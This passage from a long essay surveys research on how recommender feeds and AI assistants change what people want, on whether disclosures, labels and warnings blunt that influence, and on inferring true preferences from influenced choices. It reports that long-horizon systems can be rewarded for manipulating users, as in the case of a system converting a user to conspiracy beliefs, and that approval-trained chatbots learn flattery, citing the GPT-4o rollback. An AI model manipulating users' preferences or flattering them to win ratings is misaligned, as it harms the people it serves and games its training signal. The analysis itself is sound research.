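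The method also needs a rule for how preferences lead to choices, because clicks alone can't show this. If livelier captions raise the odds of a click and the rule leaves captions out, the model's estimates will wrongly show that people's tastes have changed. The researchers tried one mistaken rule and lost little accuracy, but real users could depart from the rule in many other ways. The simulation also can't show how often real recommenders manipulate people, because it gave its recommenders an incentive to do so.

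### Which preferences should count

Even a perfect forecast of someone's preferences does not settle which of them a system should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Eventually she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the original request.

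To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of decision-making so that the person's reward function can change, including in response to the system's actions. In their main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob scores that action at −100 before he believes in the conspiracies and +100 afterwards. Suppose doing nothing scores 0. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets −100 + 100 = 0 after two steps, which is no better than leaving him alone, but it gains another 100 with each further step. If it plans at least three steps ahead, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

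They prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first after changing to the second. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to make the change. Short-sighted systems avoid that incentive but have others. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has reason to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

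Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that designers could choose:

| What the system tries to maximise | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the preferences of that moment | Rewards turning people into people who are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction with everything, by the person's final preferences | Ignores every earlier self |
| Satisfaction by the person's initial preferences | Can lock those preferences in |
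| Satisfaction by the preferences she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on them, and can still influence her |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with a ban on influence | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Still rewards clickbait |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences that someone has judged correct | Someone has to make that judgement |
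| An improvement on inaction by every set of preferences she could come to have | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Serving the initial preferences also has problems, though it seems the safest of these options. It is roughly what a company does if it estimates a user's tastes once and then optimises for them. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when he starts using the system, it will keep him believing in them and pull him back if he starts to doubt. The system can also move someone away from the preferences it serves. Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet. If his assistant gets him to become one, he will hate it, but the assistant will go on encouraging him because he originally wanted to be a poet.

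Most readers will think that Bob's present preferences should take priority in this example, but Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. If Bob disliked exercise but would be glad of it once he had the habit, his preferences would have the same structure, and the system would be doing him a favour. So even a complete record of what someone wanted at every moment, which is far more than any platform has, would not settle which changes were legitimate.

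### Training on approval

Companies often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this to serving a person's final preferences, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Unless developers take precautions, training can then reward a chatbot for persuading people by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

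In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of release because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check.

The writing experiments suggest that approval would be no better at catching bias. In the 2023 study, 84% of the people whose views the assistant shared called it knowledgeable and expert, and only 15% of those it contradicted said it wasn't. If a developer had trained the assistant further on those opinions, they would hardly have penalized its one-sidedness. Its ratings would presumably have improved as more users came to share its view.

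### Limiting the distance from a reference

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape what people want and propose to limit how far. They compare the system's policy, π, with a reference policy, π₀. If θₜ is a person's preferences at step t, the gap between the two is:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

E_π[θₜ] is the average of the preferences she might have at step t under the system, E_π₀[θₜ] is the same under the reference, and d is a measure of the distance between them. A policy is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

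Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step t

B is a budget for total influence and δ_max is a cap on the gap at any one step.

Because the formula adds up the gap at every step, a shift of 0.1 that lasts 50 steps uses 5 units of the budget, while a shift of 0.5 that fades after 5 steps uses 2.5. A small, lasting gain from a good teacher would therefore use more of the budget than a brief infatuation. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so a system could create the largest allowed gap in a single step. The formula also compares averages. If a feed is equally likely to push someone far to the political left or far to the right, her average position stays in the centre and the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole range of outcomes would fix this last problem.

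Choosing the baseline π₀ is harder, and changing the formula won't help. Kanwal and Tran suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, while a human tutor may be the right comparison for an educational program. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already heading towards addiction or violence, since staying close to that baseline would mean letting them continue in that direction.

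A feed has no obvious reference point. Random clips, the newest clips first and no app would each leave the woman on the train with somewhat different tastes, so how much the feed seems to have changed her depends on which of them it is compared with. The random feed has the advantage that a platform can run it, but it also influences her tastes, and few people would choose it as the standard for what they ought to want.

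### If all experience changes taste

An obvious reply is that friends, schools, books and jobs also change people's tastes, and nobody thinks this makes their preferences unreal. Kanwal and Tran likewise regard influence as natural, unavoidable and not bad in itself. They cite research showing that people often come to value an option more because they chose it, especially when they had no strong preference beforehand. Asking people what they prefer can also influence their answer. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent.

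This reply shows that a learner, however careful, can't remove every influence to find the person's own preferences underneath. It doesn't show that every change is equally acceptable. Friends have limited time and other things to do, while a recommender can adjust its influence on millions of people to raise watch time. The experiments suggest that most of those people won't notice. Whether hidden influence is wrong in itself is a separate moral question.

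Several researchers have tried to define which preference changes are acceptable. Ashton and Franklin proposed asking what people prefer about their own preferences. Carroll and colleagues' strictest test requires that a system leave a person no worse off than if it had done nothing, judged by every set of preferences she might come to have. This test protects Bob under either set of preferences he might develop, but only by forbidding the system to do anything, and it would also forbid the exercise habit.

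Kanwal and Tran add four tests to their limit on influence:

- The change should not set a person's short-term wants against her goals, identity and values.
- She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- It should not rest on a growing number of factual errors.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The test of looking back is the most intuitive and the easiest to cheat, because the system may have shaped the person who looks back. Alice and Bob the conspiracy theorist would both pass it. But Bob's new beliefs would fail the test for factual errors, which is the most practical of the four because an outsider can check facts without first deciding which version of a person has authority over the others.

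The test would help with the woman on the train. If she now wants an old house, and her feed has led her to believe that a roof takes a weekend and costs little, a learner has good reason to doubt that the wish reflects what she values. If she knows what roofs cost and still wants the house, the test gives no reason to doubt her new taste. It would also give no grounds for objecting to a feed that had created that taste using only true, carefully selected clips.

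## What changes when people are told

A company that worried about its hidden influence on people could tell them about it. The app could show the woman on the train any of four messages above her queue:

- **An influence exists.** An algorithm picked these clips.
- **How it works.** The algorithm goes by how long you watched earlier clips.
- **Its purpose.** The goal is to keep you watching.
- **It may be wrong.** Some of these clips contain mistakes or favour one side.

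Researchers call all of these messages disclosure or transparency, but their effects differ. Explaining how an algorithm works can clearly change behaviour, as it did when Cen and colleagues told listeners which of their actions a music player would learn from. The evidence on the other three kinds is more mixed, and much of it comes from research on public policy.

### Nudges that people know about

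A nudge steers people by changing how options appear, without banning any of them or offering money. The most common kind is a default, an option that takes effect unless the person picks another. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark", which implies they should weaken once people know about them.

In *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants, to compare nudges with and without a message about the nudge. Across the 55 effects on behaviour, nudges with a message worked slightly better on average (g = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23, where g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). If half of people accept a default without a message, an effect of this size means about 55% accept it with one. The messages had no detectable effect on people's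 perceptions, reactions or intentions.

The effect on behaviour, 0.12, is small by the usual standards and looks fragile in the researchers' own checks, although Bruns and colleagues call it robust and medium-sized. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Two corrections for this gave estimates of −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero, while a third gave 0.40. In the experiments that also had a group without any nudge, open nudges did no better than covert ones. The results are evidence against a large loss of effectiveness when people are told about a nudge, but they don't establish a gain.

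The 117 effects also cover a narrow range of situations. Defaults account for 103 of them (88%). Only two were measured in the field, both on food choices, and they average 0.02. The largest average, 0.23, is for a mixed category that includes several studies whose messages asked people to help the researchers.

### What these experiments leave open

In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) reviewed many of the same experiments and agrees that openness seldom made a nudge less effective. But he doubts that the experiments really compared people who understood the nudge with people who didn't. In several studies, only about half the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the message. In one pair of experiments, about a third of participants noticed the default, a preselected option, on their own, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it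 out. Even if noticing the default cancelled its effect completely, the message would remove only about 40% of the effect measured without it, because many people would notice the default without the message and many others would miss it even with the message.

A message that explains a default can also act as a second nudge. Michaelsen describes a study in which the message had a larger effect than the default itself, although the difference might be due to chance. In most experiments with real consequences, the researcher sets the default and often benefits from it, for example when participants agree to answer extra questions without pay. Explaining such a default makes it clearer what the researcher wants. Many participants come from online platforms where researchers approve their work before they get paid, so, unlike an app's users, they have a reason to please whoever set the default.

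The stakes are usually low as well, and few people will resist a default over a few cents or minutes, even if they dislike being steered. But in a study of donations to charity, 62% of participants gave away part of a 50-cent bonus without a message, and 50% did with one. In an imaginary apartment purchase, another message made people less likely to accept preselected luxury features but not preselected environmentally friendly ones. Michaelsen suspects that people's reactions to a message depend on whether the nudge fits their values and interests. If so, experiments that nudge people towards things they already approve of will make openness look safer for the company than it is.

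### Explaining the purpose

The reason a company gives for explaining itself can matter too. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, asked participants on Prolific to pick a study to complete from five groups sorted by length. Everyone would receive pay for 11 minutes whatever they picked, and the researchers had preselected studies lasting 11 to 13 minutes. Some participants saw the default without an explanation. Others also read about its purpose, in a message that said either that the law required the explanation or that it was voluntary. The table gives the share who kept the default:

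| | No explanation | Explanation required by law | Voluntary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 60.7% | 56.7% | 94.3% |
| Second study | 44.4% | 52.5% | 71.4% |

The first study exaggerates the benefit of volunteering the information, because the voluntary message was in large type inside a bright frame. Of the people who saw it, 89% could identify the default's purpose, compared with 42% of those who saw the legally required message. In the second study both messages were prominent, and about the same share of people understood them, 84% and 80%. Compared with no explanation, the voluntary message still raised the share of people who kept the default by 19 percentage points. The legally required message raised it by only 8 points, a difference that could easily be chance with fewer than 60 people in each group.

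People seem to reward openness they think is sincere, at least when the purpose is harmless. Paunov and colleagues warn that a message may lose its benefit when the purpose conflicts with people's interests or convictions, and they expect this with commercial and political defaults. Telling people that an app aims to keep them watching would be a much harder test. Participants in these studies also had the explanation in front of them, whereas most people in Treiman's consent experiment chose not to read how their data would be used.

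### Labels that say an AI made something

A label saying that an AI wrote a message tells people where it came from but not whether it is right. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in 2024. Each participant read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

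The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the labels made no significant difference. The estimated gap between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The study could have missed an effect of a point or so, but the AI label probably didn't remove more than about a fifth of the persuasion. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the argument and 31% thought an AI had.

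The wording of the label may explain part of it. "Expert AI" identifies the author as an AI but also presents it as an expert. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that a plainer or more sceptical label could have a different effect. They also chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and they corrected the factual errors in the arguments, so readers had little reason to reject them. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a research review, describes other experiments in which an "AI-written" label did make health messages less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for it. In another study it covers, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model, and their belief in the theories fell further if they thought they were talking to a human.

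Labels on images have a clearer effect. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-made images. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

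But the labels that mentioned only AI hardly changed what people said they would do with the post. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered people's stated willingness to share it by 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. People may share a picture because it is funny, whether or not they believe it. These were stated intentions, so the study doesn't establish what people would do on a real platform. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) also found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

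### Warnings that an AI makes mistakes

Unlike a label of origin, a warning gives people a reason to doubt the content. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments. Participants judged whether patients had a fictional disease by whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of their tissue. For 60 pictures, an AI displayed its advice above the tissue. The advice was wrong for all ten pictures of one type and right for the rest. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

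In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong, another read that 80% was correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the type of picture that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment and message | With the AI | After the AI was gone |
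|---|---|---|
| 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 2: general warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warned groups made fewer of these mistakes every time, but the individual comparisons are weaker evidence than that pattern suggests. Vicente and Matute recommend stressing an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly in the part of the task with the clearest effect. In that part, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better only than people who had read nothing about accuracy. The second experiment best supports warnings, because people who saw one made significantly fewer mistakes overall.

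In the third experiment, the same warning barely helped while the AI was giving advice. After the AI was gone, the unwarned group's error rate differed significantly from that of people who had never had the AI, but the warned group's did not. This suggests that the warning kept people from carrying the AI's bias into their own decisions. The evidence is indirect, though, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

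People can also know that an AI makes mistakes without knowing which advice to reject. In the first experiment, the students who had read nothing about accuracy later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but they had followed more of its bad advice than the other groups.

### Alerts about biased search results

Earlier work on search engines tested warnings that identified which side the bias favoured. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Putting pages that favoured one candidate at the top of search results moved voters towards that candidate, and few of them noticed.

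In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated one of these experiments and added alerts. The 3,600 participants, mostly Americans, read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for British prime minister in 2015, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes on an imitation search engine and answered again. Everyone could open the same 30 pages. A third of participants saw the pages favouring Cameron first, a third saw those favouring Miliband first, and the rest saw the two kinds alternate.

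The researchers measured the effect in the two biased groups as:

shift = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people who supported the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number who did so afterwards. Without an alert, the shift was 39.0%. If 400 of 800 people had supported the candidate at first, 556 would have done so afterwards, a rise from 50% to about 70% of the group.

A banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured reduced the shift to 22.1%. Adding a mark beside every result to show whom it favoured reduced the shift to 13.8%, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 57% in the same example. With these marks, people also spent more time on lower results and clicked on them more often, especially around the point where the pages began to favour the other candidate. Only changing the ranking itself, by alternating results that favoured each candidate, removed the effect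 completely.

Without an alert, the 8.1% of people whose comments mentioned the bias shifted by 67.9%, compared with 36.8% for everyone else. With the banner, the pattern reversed, and people who mentioned the bias shifted by 16.7% while the others shifted by 23.6%. One possible reason, according to *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all*, is that people trust computer output too much. They might take results that favour one candidate as a sign that he is better.

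That explanation is uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned who saw alerts but couldn't control who noticed the bias. They also measured awareness by asking whether anything about the results had bothered people, then looking for words such as "biased" in the answers. This misses people who noticed the bias but didn't mind it. Only 21.5% of people counted as aware even when a banner announced the bias.

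### A chatbot that seems to favour the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied the question in conversations with AI. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, for three rounds. ChatGPT had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view without deceiving them.

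Before it began, a quarter of participants saw only a waiting screen. Another quarter read that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about a left-wing bias and Democrats about a right-wing one. One of these groups also read about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photo of him with a politician from the opposing party.

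Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who read the simpler warning about the opposing party and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. These two warnings therefore reduced the persuasion by 23% and 28%, and the results for both differed significantly from those for the general warning about bias. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34.4% reversed their view without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the strongest warning.

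People who read the strongest warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more. Their resistance isn't evidence of better judgement, because the model was arguing for a view that most economists accept. Both parties became harder to persuade, even though they had read opposite descriptions of the same model. A warning like this can make people less likely to be misled by a chatbot, but also less likely to give up a mistaken belief when the chatbot tells them the truth.

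### Why some messages work and others don't

The chatbot experiment suggests that a warning works better when it names the direction of the bias, but dislike of the opposing party could also explain the result. The warnings that named a direction also linked ChatGPT to the participant's political opponents, while the general one said that developers try to correct bias. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group who read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. Most participants in the search-alert experiment were Americans with little at stake in a British election, yet the alerts still reduced the shift by 43% to 65%. Partisan dislike is therefore probably not the only reason that naming a direction works.

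Direction may matter less when people can check the answer themselves. The general warning in the tissue experiments didn't say which pictures the AI would get wrong, but people could see the cells on the screen. Someone reading about an unfamiliar policy or candidate has nothing similar to compare the message with. Epstein and colleagues cite a study of vaccine searches in which general warnings about misleading information did little unless they came with clear factual information.

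A disclosure weakens an influence only if it also gives people a reason to resist. An AI label gives them one for a photograph, because a generated picture is not evidence that an event took place. It gives them much less reason to resist an argument about importing drugs, which can be equally sound whoever wrote it. This could be why labels reduced belief in the images but did not make the policy arguments less persuasive, although neither study compared the two directly. The voluntary explanation of a default instead gave people a reason to cooperate.

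Finally, people need to be able to act on the message. People could use the marks beside the search results to choose which page to open next, and many changed which pages they opened. But a message can fail even when it comes early enough to act on. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing experiments, warnings failed both before and after the task, possibly because participants found it hard to tell which of their ideas had come from the assistant.

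A feed can be even harder to correct for than a biased page of search results. In the election experiment, every group had access to all 30 pages, so someone who distrusted the ranking could scroll down to pages favouring the other candidate. The woman on the train might learn that her feed favours clips that keep people watching, but the message wouldn't show her the clips the feed had left out.

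## Recovering preferences from influenced choices

A company may know that its feed influences people, and even tell them so, but not know what they would have chosen without that influence. Economists have the same problem with pension plans that enrol people by default and with forms that list one option first. Some now compare the choices people make under different influences and rely on the ones that stay the same, instead of looking for a situation free of influence. They call such an influence a frame, meaning a feature of the situation that changes people's choices but not their preferences.

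### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that X is better for a person than Y if she never picks Y when X is available, whatever the frame. If the woman on the train picks restoration over football in the morning and in the evening, and whichever clip comes first, then restoration is better for her. If she picks whatever comes first, the rule doesn't rank the two. In a later revision of the approach, Bernheim gives the example of someone whose lowest selling price for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on the frame. He would conclude that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to her, without narrowing the range further.

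Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. The rule also never ranks a rejected option above the one a person chose instead, provided she chose under a frame that counts. Every other rule with this second property settles fewer comparisons.

Even so, it can leave a lot unsettled. Suppose a shopper buys strawberry jam whenever the shop has only one other flavour, whatever it is, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavours. Buying nothing may be best for her, since she chose it with every flavour available. Or strawberry jam may be best, since she chose it over each of the other flavours, and over buying nothing, when the decision was easier. Bernheim and Rangel think her choices support both views. A feed that draws on thousands of clips would probably produce many such ties.

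Someone also has to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if another person made the choice on her behalf. A car is red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option, while when she picks it is part of the act of choosing. By this test, a clip's presenter is part of the clip and its place in the queue is a frame. A caption is harder to classify, because she reads it while choosing but may also enjoy it.

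Bernheim and Rangel would leave out choices by people who misunderstood their options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, though they know that traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that the visitors are willing to be hit by a car. The same reasoning applies to people who don't know that their options have been selected. A woman who believes she has seen everything posted that day doesn't realise that she could find more by searching, so her choice of a third restoration clip is suspect. A simple test of what she knew could be enough evidence to leave it out.

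But a user who has never heard of the filter makes all her choices on the app under this misunderstanding, and excluding them all would leave nothing to learn from. When most of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people who understand their situation. In Norway, about 60% of people aged 50 and over reported no awareness of algorithms. A platform that followed this advice there would infer most of its older users' preferences from the choices of a better-informed minority, who may well want different things.

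Suppose the woman plans in the morning to watch a documentary and then picks restoration clips in the evening. If we ask her in the morning which choice should count and she says the plan, her answer is another choice made in advance, as far removed from the evening as the plan was. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices about choices can't settle such conflicts, because they can contradict one another and each would need a further choice to confirm it. The proposal to tell welcome changes in taste from unwelcome ones by asking what people prefer about their own preferences has the same problem.

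### When each person chooses only once

To apply this rule, an observer needs to see the same person choose under several frames, but often sees only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work with groups instead. In their hypothetical example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data to target advertising, and 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, compared with 65% when they have to opt out. Most customers therefore seem to object under the first frame and approve under the second.

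Goldin and Reck reconcile the two figures with four assumptions:

1. The default doesn't change what people want. It may change how much trouble they have to go to, but not which outcome they would rather have. The weather fails this test, since someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer really does want different things.
2. The default a customer gets has nothing to do with what she would choose. Assigning defaults at random guarantees this.
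3. People who would choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option. These are the consistent choosers.
4. The default pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. Nobody allows the use of her data only when she has to opt in.

A customer who opts in has gone against the default, so she would also have allowed the use of her data if that had been the default. That makes 40% who allow it either way. By the same reasoning, the 35% who opt out would have refused either way. Together they make up 75% of customers, and the other 25% go along with whatever the default is. If A is the share who allow it under opt-in and R is the share who refuse under opt-out, then the share of consistent choosers who prefer to allow it is:

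A / (A + R) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) = 53%

The choices don't reveal what the remaining 25% want, so the share of all customers who want the company to use their data could be anywhere from 40%, if none of the 25% want it, to 65%, if all of them do. These are the two percentages the company started with.

These limits depend heavily on the assumption that the default pushes everyone the same way. Without it, the population's share could be anything from 5% to 100%. If some customers always do the opposite of the default, the formula wrongly counts them as consistent choosers, half on each side, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. The 53% estimate is then only a minimum for the true consistent choosers.

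Goldin and Reck applied the method to records from a large American health care and insurance company. Until April 1998, new employees had to opt in to the company's pension plan. After that, the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and enrolment rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. The consistent choosers are the 49.1% who enrolled under opt-in and the 14.1% who refused under opt-out, together 63.2% of employees. Of these, 77.7% preferred to enrol.

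Estimating what all employees wanted requires a further assumption about those who followed the default. If their preferences matched those of consistent choosers with the same income, age, sex and race, about 75% of all employees preferred to enrol in the pension. Goldin and Reck also tried a model in which people stick with the default when they have too little to gain from leaving it, which gave an estimate of about 69%. The two methods differ more on the people who followed the default, of whom 71% wanted to enrol by the first method and 56% by the second.

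Employees had to stay two years to keep the company's contributions. In groups where fewer consistent choosers wanted the pension, fewer people were still at the company after two years. Someone who expects to leave soon has a good reason not to enrol, so this suggests that the estimates reflect what people wanted and not just some other bias. A platform would also need an outside check like this, because it can't test all four assumptions using the choices alone.

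### Using a message about the algorithm as the frame

Goldin and Reck don't apply their method to people's awareness of algorithms, but a platform could try, with "told" and "not told" as the two frames. Suppose an app offers its users a restoration clip and a football clip, and puts restoration first because its algorithm predicts that this will keep them watching longer. A random half of the users see a message explaining why restoration is first. 70% of users pick restoration without the message, and 55% with it.

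If the four assumptions hold, 55% of users would pick restoration whether or not they had seen the message, and 30% would pick football either way. The other 15% would pick restoration only if they hadn't seen the message. Of the 85% who choose consistently, about 65% prefer restoration. Among all users, between 55% and 70% prefer it.

The same numbers help interpret a single click. A user who picks football without seeing the message has gone against the frame, so she probably prefers football. A user who picks restoration without seeing it is harder to interpret. Of every 70 such users, 55 would have made the same choice with the message, so there is a 79% chance that her choice didn't depend on being unaware. Comparing the two groups directly tests how far a platform can trust inferences from unaware users, and it requires only a count of clicks in each group. Random assignment satisfies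 one of the four assumptions, but the other three are doubtful here.

Some people dislike being steered. A user who would have enjoyed the restoration clip may refuse it once she knows that the app put it first to hold her attention. The message has changed the option for her, from a clip about an old house to a clip that a company is using to keep her on its app. All of the 15% could be people like her, and the clicks would look the same. The experiment with warnings about ChatGPT's political bias illustrates the risk, because the warnings made people resist arguments for views that most economists accept.

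A platform could look for this reaction by putting the two clips in random order and telling some users, truthfully, that the app usually favours restoration but hasn't done so today. If these users pick restoration less often than users who see the clips in random order without the message, the message itself must have put them off, since the order favours neither clip in either group.

A message can also push people in different directions. One user may avoid the clip the algorithm favours, while another takes the algorithm's prediction as a recommendation. Suppose 45% always pick restoration, 20% always pick football, 25% pick restoration only without the message and 10% pick it only with the message. Restoration is again picked by 70% without the message and 55% with it, so the formula again gives 85% consistent choosers, 65% of whom prefer restoration. Actually, 65% are consistent, and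 69% of those prefer restoration. If equal numbers moved in each direction, the totals wouldn't change, and the platform would wrongly conclude that the message had affected nobody.

Goldin and Reck checked for this in the pension data by looking for any group of employees whose enrolment fell when the company made it automatic, and found none. A platform could run the same check by age or by how often people use the app, though opposite reactions within a group would still cancel out. Seeing how the same person chooses under both frames would be better, but someone who has learned about the algorithm can't go back to not knowing. She can therefore see the frames in only one order, and the order may affect what she picks.

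The assumption about consistent choosers is the weakest. People may make the same choice with or without the message because they have a firm preference, or because the influence works just as well when it is disclosed. For example, labels naming an AI as the author did not measurably make AI-written policy arguments less persuasive. A researcher comparing responses to labelled and unlabelled arguments would therefore classify almost everyone as a consistent chooser, and would count the opinions they held afterwards as their preferences, including the part that the argument had produced.

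Goldin and Reck acknowledge that if a bias affects people equally under both frames, their method gets preferences wrong in the same way as ordinary revealed preference. Their example is someone who overvalues immediate rewards whichever option is the default. For the woman on the train, the equivalent would be a taste for old houses that a month of clips has given her. A message today wouldn't undo that taste, so she would pick restoration with or without it. The comparison can show whether her choice depends on not knowing about the algorithm, but not where her taste came from.

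Finally, many people don't read messages. If only half of the users in the example read theirs, the share picking restoration in that group would be 62.5% instead of 55%. The formula would then count 92.5% of users as consistent choosers, because people who missed the message look the same in the data as people it didn't sway.

### A warning that makes the frame weaker

Goldin and Reck suggest using a decision quality instrument, which is anything that makes people less sensitive to a frame without changing what they want. Examples are a simpler form, less time pressure or a warning about the bias. They treat the warning as one of these instruments, not as a frame.

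They illustrate it by extending the example of the company that wants to use its customers' data. With the instrument, 45% allow it under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. Consistent choosers now make up 95% of customers, up from 75%, and the extra 20% would otherwise have followed the default. The share who consistently allow the use of their data has risen only from 40% to 45%, so just a quarter of these extra people want to allow it.

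Among the first 75%, a narrow majority wanted to let the company use their data. With the instrument, we can infer that the share among all customers must be between 45% and 50%. The people who were easiest to influence were less likely to want this than the rest, so an estimate based only on the firmer choosers would have wrongly suggested that most customers did.

An app could use its message in the same way. It would put restoration first for half its users and football first for the other half, then show the message to a random half of each group. If the order matters less to people who see the message, the difference shows what people want when the message stops them from following the order. This is probably the better design, because the order of two clips is much closer to a true frame than knowledge of an algorithm is. The message still must not change people's preferences, so a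 dislike of being steered would spoil this test too.

### What people do and what they say they want

All these methods start from choices, but people can regret a choice they would make under every frame. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

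In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. The platform wants to make her happy but sees only how long she stays. After each item, the thoughtful self remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and the time each item takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is also a probability p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one, whether or not the thoughtful self wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If she visits at all, then on average:

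items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the thoughtful self is interested, and the second covers the time when only the impulsive self keeps her there. With v = 2 and W = 1, four kinds of content would give these results:

| Content | q | p | Items watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not moreish | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
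| Fairly moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Not moreish, interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A visit of nine items can be worth 9 to her or 1, and the platform can't tell which from the length of the visit. If the platform keeps making the content more moreish, her visits lengthen until, at ten items, they are worth nothing to her. Beyond that point, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest social media users suddenly delete their accounts.

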